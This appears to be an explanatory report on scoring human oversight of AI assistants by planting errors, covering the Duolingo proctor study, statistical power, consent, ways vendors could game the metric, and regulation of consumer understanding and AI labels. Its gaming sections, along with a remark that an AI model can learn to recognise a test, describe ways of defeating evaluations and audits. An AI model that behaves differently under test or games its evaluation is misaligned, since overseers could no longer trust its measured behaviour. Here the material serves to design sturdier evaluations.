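With a catch rate *c* from *n* planted errors and a false rejection rate *r* from *m* correct items, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its chance error) is

√(c(1 − c)/n + r(1 − r)/m).

This gives about 0.057 for both designs in the table. The difference between them is 0.20, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.36. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the ordinary design is better, but has little idea by how much.

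Telling apart designs with closer scores takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 520 planted errors and 520 correct items for each design. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 2,070 of each. These numbers assume independent results. If each employee contributes ten results that are slightly correlated (0.1), the evaluator needs almost twice as many. Adding only correct items, which are cheaper, helps some designs more than others. With 1,000 correct items instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.034 for the blanket warning but only to 0.050 for the ordinary design, where most of the random variation comes from the planted errors.

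Planting errors more densely changes how people behave. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could make diagrams with an AI system whose error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the system. People are also better at finding things that turn up often, so dense planting would make them look more careful than they are in ordinary use. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied added threats to only 2.9% of images. If an evaluator planted an error in one amount out of 50, collecting 2,070 planted errors would require more than 100,000 amounts per design, which only a widely used product would have.

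Scoring individuals is even harder. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers, required about 100 projected images per officer. A reliability of 0.9, which they consider ideal when a score has consequences for the person, required 481 on average. An employee who files a few claims a month will not see that many planted errors, so the evaluator should use the score to judge the assistant's design rather than the employee.

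### Fabricated alerts in a language exam

A study at Duolingo, which runs an online English exam, comes close to using this metric in real work. Software raises an alert when a test taker's typing rhythm suggests copying instead of composing. Human proctors then watch the recording and decide whether to uphold the alert. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fabricated alerts to sessions with no sign of cheating and mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them.

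They did this with 170 sessions in early 2025 and another 170 that July. Between the two rounds, Duolingo changed the proctors' guidelines. It removed irregular typing from the list of suspicious behaviours, added the presence of an outside resource to the list, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw something suspicious in the video. A fabricated alert corresponds to a planted error here, and a genuine alert to a correct item.

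| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| Score | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The first result alone justifies planting errors. Reviewers consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks but accepted half of the fabricated alerts, according to *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about the study (Ortmann Lee, 2026).

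The new guidelines probably helped, but Belzak and colleagues didn't randomly assign proctors to the old or new guidelines. They compared sessions held months apart, and the exam had changed in the meantime, so something else may account for part of the 0.17 increase.

Nobody had verified the genuine alerts either, and some were presumably false. Suppose 18% were false, and proctors rejected those as often as they rejected the fabricated ones. That alone would produce a rejection rate of 9% under the original guidelines (18% of 50%) and 13% under the revised ones (18% of 71%). So proctors may have upheld every valid alert both times, in which case the scores would be 0.50 and 0.71. The figures fit this explanation as well as they fit the trade-off Belzak and colleagues see, in which more cautious proctors also dismiss more valid alerts. To use the formula properly, an evaluator needs items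 that someone has confirmed are correct.

The averages also hide large differences between groups of test takers. Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the fabricated alerts against Western test takers, 40% of those against Indian test takers and 18% of those against Chinese test takers. Under the revised guidelines, they rejected 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so these percentages are rough, but a metric used for important decisions should report results for each group separately.

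### Attacking the metric

Suppose the maker of the expense assistant needs a good score to win a contract. The maker starts with the ordinary design, which scores 0.50, and wants a higher score without improving the product.

If the company chooses the planted errors, it can make them obvious, for instance by turning $34 into $3,400. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the same experts using the same system would score 0.19, 0.31 or 0.45, depending only on how large the errors were. Planted errors can also look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that almost one in six projected threats lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which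 made them easier to spot. The overall effect was small, though, as the paper estimates that officers would have missed 12.8% of the threats without this flaw, instead of 11.7%.

To prevent this, an outside evaluator should choose the errors from the assistant's real mistakes, keeping the same mix of large and small ones. Subtle errors are the most likely to be missed and cause trouble. Some tasks should contain no planted error, so that people can't assume there is always something to find. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, planted no errors in two of its five tasks and made the errors in the other three plausible in context. However, someone has to collect real mistakes first, and the collection goes out of date when the model changes.

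An easier trick is forced confirmation, where the company asks "Have you checked this amount?" on every line and reports the clicks as checks. Mitchell and colleagues describe how repeated requests like this lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. This metric gives no credit for confirmations, but the company might still try to count a click on "report a problem" as a correction even when the employee still submits the wrong fare. The evaluator should therefore compare what the assistant proposed with what the employee finally submitted. Ortmann Lee similarly recommends recording what users change or delete after they accept a suggestion. This comparison requires the evaluator to see more of people's work and to wait until they finish it.

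The company could also test the assistant only on claims with a single clear receipt. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing claims from ordinary use, as with any core task. But someone has to work out which amounts in a complicated claim are right before planting an error in it, and this takes longest for the most important claims.

The score can also be raised by driving away the people who would have lowered it. Suppose 100 employees each see one planted error, and 20 of the 40 who would have missed it get tired of a new checking screen and abandon their claims. If the evaluator counts only finished claims, the catch rate rises to 60 out of 80, and the score from 0.50 to 0.65. Counting abandoned claims as misses brings the score back to 0.50, but unfairly lowers it if some people left because they had noticed the error and preferred to fill in the form by hand. To find out, the evaluator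 can check whether people who see no planted errors abandon their claims as often.

A company that knows the test can train for its format. If every planted error swaps two digits, the company can add a feature that looks for swapped digits, and employees will catch all the planted errors while missing a fare in the wrong currency. Users may learn the format too. At the airport, officers spotted a growing share of the projected threats over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was skill and how much was familiarity with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. Keeping the types of error secret and changing them often would help, but then this year's score wouldn't be directly comparable with last year's. Reusing some old errors would make it comparable, but the company may already know them.

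Finally, the company can change how much there is to click. The remedy suggested in tianpan.co's example of longer answers winning a test is to divide clicks by the number of things a user could have clicked. One click then counts as a third if there are three suggestions and a seventh if there are seven. But this encourages companies to offer only one suggestion. The company behind the expense assistant could exploit division in the opposite way, by having employees accept or reject the date and shop name as well as the amount. If this adds 100 correct items that nobody would reject, the false rejection rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the score rises to 0.55. Before seeing the interface, the evaluator should decide what counts as an item, such as one amount from one receipt. Each kind of task needs its own definition, because one that suits expense claims won't suit travel plans.

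An evaluator who can make only one of these changes should probably stop the company from choosing the planted errors. In Dong and colleagues' data, the size of the errors alone more than doubled the score.

### When is it acceptable to plant an error?

Planting an error deceives someone who is trying to get something done, so the evaluator has to limit the harm. Belzak and colleagues used only sessions in which the test takers already had certified results, so no one could lose a university place because of a fabricated alert. At airports, an officer who spots a projected threat learns immediately that it wasn't real, and must then examine the bag again with the projection removed, in case there is a real threat.

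The same principle would let an evaluator put a wrong taxi fare in a claim, as long as they restore the right one before anyone pays it. It would rule out adding nuts to an allergic customer's dinner or changing the dose in an answer about medicine. Even if a correction came a minute later, the person might already have acted on the wrong dose, or might remember it instead of the right one. Evaluators should test those cases with simulated orders and patients, even though people may behave less naturally.

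Consent is harder to get. The proctors at Duolingo didn't know about the fabricated alerts, and the paper doesn't describe asking for their agreement or telling them afterwards. Airport officers do know that the system tests them, and their scores still predict how they do in covert tests. An evaluator could likewise ask employees to agree to a few deliberately wrong amounts over the next six months. Some would probably then check more carefully, as people did when researchers told them that a study was about phishing. The effect should be weaker, though, when employees don't know which week or claim to watch. Those who agree may also be unusually careful, so the evaluator should report how many refused.

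Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which regulations in many countries require, according to another paper by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger. Airports use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. The European Union prescribes extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores. That may be reasonable for airport security, but for an expense assistant, the evaluator should withhold individual results from the employer and delete the names once the analysis is done.

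People should also learn afterwards which amount was wrong and what the right one was. Even those who caught the error should be told, since they may otherwise think the assistant is less reliable than it is. But anyone who has just heard about a planted error is likely to look for another. The cleanest solution is to plant one error per person and tell them as soon as they submit the claim, so a comparison that needs 2,070 planted errors per design also needs 2,070 people per design.

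## Can regulators hold companies to such metrics?

A company that scores badly when an evaluator plants errors can stop paying for the evaluation. A regulator could remove that option by legally requiring a minimum score, much as governments limit factory emissions. The American law professor Lauren Willis has worked out how such a rule could apply to what customers understand, mainly for products like bank accounts, loans and medicines.

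### Regulating what customers understand

Consumer law often regulates what companies disclose. A bank that charges an overdraft fee has to state the fee, and it complies even if no customer notices. *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (Willis, 2015) proposes regulating the result instead. For example, the law could require that at least 80% of the customers who pay a fee know that it exists and how much it is when they decide to make the payment that triggers it. The bank could choose how to meet this requirement, such as by texting customers before the payment or by simplifying the fee.

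When a product is too complicated to explain, or customers would rather not spend time on it, Willis suggests testing whether it suits the people who buy it. The US already does this when a medicine moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale. The manufacturer first sells it in a few shops, and researchers check whether buyers have the right symptoms and take it as the label directs. The regulator has rejected drugs that 24% of buyers wrongly chose for themselves and accepted drugs that 5% wrongly chose, without explaining these numbers. Willis would repeat the test after approval, because companies then tend to drop warnings from their advertising.

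The overdraft rule concerns a core task, since the customers are making real payments, but it tests recall. Someone can know the exact fee and still overdraw by accident. The medicine test is closer to an action measure because it is based on what people bought and how they used it.

Independent auditors would do the testing. The companies would pay them but not choose them, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. Willis proposes assigning auditors at random, and notes that a US housing agency assigned property appraisers in rotation until 1994. For the overdraft fee, auditors could survey a random sample of customers who had just paid it. Some of those customers may have learned about the fee from being charged, so the survey could overstate what they knew beforehand.

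The threshold is harder to justify. Ideally, regulators would raise it until the cost of informing one more customer exceeded the benefit, but they can't measure either at the start. They could use the industry median instead, but that would achieve little if only 5% of each company's customers knew about the fee. Or they could require roughly the level of understanding that their own best disclosure achieves in laboratory tests. Willis expects regulators to adjust the threshold as results come in.

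The mildest penalty would be an investigation. A regulator could also make a company refund fees, or bar it from enforcing a contract term until it shows that enough customers understand the term. James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the article enthusiastically for Jotwell, considers this last remedy the most elegant.

Others think the idea is unworkable. Willis quotes Thomas Durkin and Gregory Elliehausen, who wrote in a book on consumer credit that "it is not possible to legislate comprehension of anything". But a regulator can leave the explaining to companies and just make confusion expensive for those that profit from it. Companies are good at getting messages across when they want to. In a survey of Facebook users that Willis cites, more than three-quarters had never read the terms of service, yet most understood 21 of the 25 terms that affected their privacy.

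There is little direct evidence on whether the rule would work well enough to justify its cost. Willis recommends trying it first in settlements with individual companies. *Consumer confusion audits and performance-based regulation* (King, 2023) recounts that she and two colleagues advised Australia's financial regulator on the rule's feasibility in 2018. Her later article *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies* extends the idea to competition law but concedes that its effectiveness there "remains to be seen".

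### Tall chimneys and cars that recognised the test

Willis expects companies to look for ways to pass the test without informing customers. She wouldn't mind much if a bank posted the answers online, because customers who looked them up would learn about the fee. A badly written test is a bigger problem, since a company could teach people which answer to choose without teaching them what it means. She would therefore add questions about things the company doesn't do, and word some questions so that the right answer is "false". Regulators would also interview a few customers in depth to check that the test measures understanding.

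Her comparison with pollution includes an example of gaming. When regulators first set emissions standards, companies built taller smokestacks, which reduced the pollution recorded by ground-level monitors but not the amount emitted. Regulators responded by including smokestack height in the calculation.

Volkswagen could game emissions tests because regulators approved new models in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised this test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy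 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

The European Union had already been preparing a road test, and from September 2017 new car models had to pass one as well as the laboratory test. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, but the EU later tightened this. Roadside measurements have since shown that diesel cars approved under the new rules emit far less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. Public anger and the threat of lawsuits probably helped too.

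The road test still covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car could in principle detect the equipment attached to it. Roadside sensors that measure passing traffic are harder to prepare for because the manufacturer doesn't know when they are measuring and the car doesn't detect it. Evaluators of an AI system get the same advantage by sampling ordinary sessions after they have ended. This matters at least as much for AI, because a model can learn to recognise a test without being programmed to.

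### What British financial companies have to test

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies in the UK, has adopted part of this approach. Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, companies must communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand. "Where appropriate", they must also test their communications beforehand and monitor the effects afterwards. A company that finds a problem has to correct it, in some cases by changing the product as well as the wording. But the companies do the testing themselves, and the rules set no pass mark.

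Under one part of the rules, if a letter asks customers to do something and far fewer respond than the company expected, the FCA treats this as a sign that they didn't understand the letter. In some one-to-one conversations, the rules also require companies to ask customers whether they understand, but the answers are less informative than customers' actions because many people will say yes to end the call.

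The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) reviewed how this works in practice, drawing partly on a survey of 38 companies. Some said they had tested their communications but offered little evidence, and the tests were often superficial or one-off. Several still treated sales figures or an absence of complaints as proof that customers understood, although a confused customer may buy the product and never notice a problem.

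The FCA praises one company that tested its communications with customers in vulnerable circumstances and aimed for at least 80% correct recall of the key points. The company revised and retested each text until it reached the target. This is much better than no testing, but each retest is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose 75% of customers understand each version, and the company asks 50 new customers one question each time. Each version then has a 26% chance of reaching 80% by luck, and the chance that at least one of five versions does so is 78%. The company could correct for this by testing the successful version once more on new customers and reporting only that result.

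### Does an AI label have to work?

The EU's AI Act contains the most extensive duties to tell people about AI. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its four duties:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market | Design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI |
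| Providers | Mark generated images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them |
| Deployers, who use AI systems in their work | Tell people when a system recognises their emotions or sorts them by biometric data |
| Deployers | Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest |

The transparency rules have exceptions, such as when it is obvious that someone is dealing with an AI. According to the trade publication emailexpert, systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, and the maximum fine for breaching the rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported from Poland that this extension has ended.

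The Act sets technical requirements for the marks, which must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. A regulator could test this by editing or compressing a marked image and checking whether software still detects the mark.

For notices that people read, the law mainly regulates presentation. A notice must be clear and distinguishable, and must appear no later than the first interaction. Providers can choose the format, as long as they take account of groups such as children and people with disabilities. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the notices that the Commission considers inadequate include one buried in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant", and a general banner saying that services on the website use AI.

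These rules prevent the most obvious evasions. The Commission also wants providers to keep people "effectively and consistently informed" for as long as the system is in use, but Article 50 doesn't specify how many people must be aware of the notice or understand it. A regulator will therefore find it much easier to check that the notice exists and looks right than to check whether it keeps people informed.

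According to the Commission, the notice should also help people avoid relying too much on AI and decide how far to trust it. A user can know that they are talking to a chatbot and still accept all its mistakes, so a regulator would have to measure reliance to find out whether a notice achieves this purpose, for instance by planting errors in the chatbot's answers and checking whether users accept them.

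A draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice went a little further. According to Mondaq, it called for providers to test and periodically assess whether their labelling works. As with the FCA's rules, the companies would be assessing themselves.

The exceptions can be gamed too. Deployers don't have to label text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A publisher could have an editor approve hundreds of articles a day without reading them closely. The Commission anticipates a similar problem with chatbots, and says that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose. A regulator could check whether reviews are real by measuring how often editors change or reject texts, or by planting errors in a sample before the editors see it.

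### Whether people notice labels

Research on older disclosures suggests that a well-designed label may not be enough. *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (Willis, 2019) describes how a US regulator spent three years perfecting a mortgage disclosure in the laboratory. When academics added some idle chat from a salesperson to a simulated sale, people's understanding of the disclosures fell sharply. Even in the laboratory, only about 40% of people could use a model notice about how banks share personal data to pick the bank that shared less and give an accurate reason.

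A label can also fail because something else on the page is more prominent. In an experiment that Willis's 2015 article describes, people saw an advertisement promising savings of "up to 47%" on heating bills. About half believed that at least half of buyers could expect to save about that much. A disclaimer in small type that the average saving was 25% didn't correct the impression.

The case of Hawaiian Punch, a fruit drink, is closest to what Willis proposes. In the 1970s, US regulators accused the manufacturer of suggesting that the drink was mostly juice. Under a settlement, the company had to educate consumers until 67% of all fruit-drink consumers, 80% of prospective customers or 95% of recent buyers knew that the drink contained less than 20% juice. It began stating on the packaging that the drink contained "not less than 11% natural fruit juices". The company took ten years to reach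 the 67% benchmark, and even then only about 70% of recent buyers knew.

This case shows that a true statement on a package may achieve little, but it is weaker evidence of whether performance rules work, because the company had little reason to hurry. If the company had lost money every month until it reached the benchmark, it might have found a better method than a line of text.

None of these studies tested AI labels. A sentence at the start of a chat is easier to notice than a clause in a mortgage form, and learning that a caller is a machine may be enough to make someone hang up. A label on a deepfake is harder to notice, because people often see a video for a few seconds while doing something else. Regulators could test whether the label works by asking a random sample of viewers soon afterwards whether the video was real, or by comparing how often people share it as genuine with and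 without the label.

Labels have other uses, even if few people read them. Willis wants to keep disclosure rules alongside performance rules, partly because standard disclosures make products easier to compare. A machine-readable mark can also help a journalist or a platform identify a fake that most viewers would miss.

### Audits that a company can see coming

A regulator that relies on companies' own figures also has to decide when to check them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure twice a year for six years. The true figure changes slightly each time. The auditor checks some of the reports and flags one if it differs from the true figure by more than

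1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the reported share and *n* is the number of cases behind it. This allows for chance, and the allowance grows as *n* shrinks. If the company reports 50% from 1,000 cases, it can be off by 3.1 percentage points before the auditor flags it. With 100 cases, it can be off by 9.8 points. A company that wants to add 5 points can therefore avoid detection by reporting on fewer cases.

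Burnat and Davidson tested five tactics. The table shows three of them, with the average number of reports the company filed before the one that exposed it. The last column gives the total exaggeration in unaudited reports for a company that exaggerates every time. For example, exaggerating by 5 percentage points on 1,000 cases in each of eight unaudited reports comes to 400 cases.

| Audit policy | Adds 5 points every time | Adds 5 points and reports on only 100 cases | Adds 5 points only when no audit is due | Unaudited exaggeration (first tactic) |
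|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never caught | Never caught | 550 |
| Every third report | 2.0 | Never caught | Never caught | 400 |
| Four random reports, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught | 400 |
| Every third report, with at least 500 cases required | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never caught | 400 |
| Every fourth report, then all reports after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never caught | Never caught | 200 |

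None of the five policies did best against every kind of gaming. Requiring a minimum number of cases was the only policy that caught the company that left cases out. Auditing every report after a suspicious one was slower to catch a company that always exaggerated, but it halved the unaudited exaggeration compared with auditing every third report. No policy caught a company that knew the audit dates and reported honestly only on those dates.

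Keeping the random audit dates secret solved that problem. The auditor then caught a company that exaggerated in every report after an average of 1.3 reports, and one that tried to guess the dates after 2.1. It caught both in all 30 runs. A sensible regulator would probably combine secret dates, a minimum number of cases and extra audits after a suspicious result, although the benchmark didn't test all three together.

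Another tactic was to calculate the figure in five defensible ways and report the highest. This added about 4.5 points, and an auditor who checked every third report caught it after 2.7 reports on average. But the auditor's rule also flags an honest company in about 5% of audits, so over four audits it has roughly an 18% chance of flagging that company at least once. A stricter statistical rule keeps that chance near 5% but delays detection of this tactic to 4.2 reports. A regulator could investigate companies flagged by the first rule and fine only those flagged by the stricter one.

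Burnat and Davidson's results show which tactics a policy can catch in principle, not what companies will do, because their simulated companies gain nothing from cheating, lose nothing when caught, and don't change tactics. The simulated auditor also knows the true figure exactly. An auditor checking a measure of user experience would have to estimate it from a separate sample of users, so small exaggerations would be harder to detect.

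### Small companies and difficult customers

Performance rules cost more than disclosure rules, as Willis acknowledges, because someone has to test customers regularly and the regulator has to check the auditors. Companies would pass much of their cost on in higher prices.

The burden would fall most heavily on small companies. To estimate a share near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a sample of about 246 people if the company has a million customers, and about 135, nearly half, if it has 300. The minimum number of cases in Burnat and Davidson's simulation would also flag a small company that had nothing to hide. Willis suggests that the regulator pay for these tests or exempt small companies. Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, two law professors with a similar proposal, would cover only sellers with more than 500 employees or $20 million in annual retail sales. Those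 limits would suit AI badly, since a company with 30 employees can have millions of users. A limit based on the number of users and the harm a mistake could do would make more sense.

Testing also reveals who is easy to confuse. A company could use the results to find customers who won't notice a high price, which is one reason Willis wants outside auditors to do the testing. With an AI assistant, the auditor would also see parts of people's conversations, so the regulator should limit what the auditor records and give the company only totals.

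Like any minimum score, an 80% threshold tempts companies just below it to game the test and gives those above it no reason to improve. Willis therefore prefers penalties that grow with the shortfall and rewards for exceeding the benchmark, such as a longer wait until the next test. This removes the sudden jump in penalties at 80%, but a company can still profit from gaming the test if that is cheaper than informing people.

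The most harmful way to reach a target may be to get rid of the customers who are hardest to serve. Suppose 700 of a company's 1,000 customers find its product easy to understand, and 90% of them pass the test. The other 300 read less well, and half of them pass. The company scores 78% and fails. If it turns away 100 of the second group, it scores 81% and passes, although nobody understands the product better. Willis worries that companies would steer their marketing away from people with low literacy. She points out that disclosures also have unequal effects, because the people who use them tend to be better educated, and that clearer fees would help poorer customers most.

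Auditors could make this tactic less rewarding by testing more people from the groups that struggle and reporting their results separately. In this example, the second group would still score 50% however many of its members the company turned away, unless the company could tell in advance which ones would fail. A capable AI assistant might predict this from how they write.
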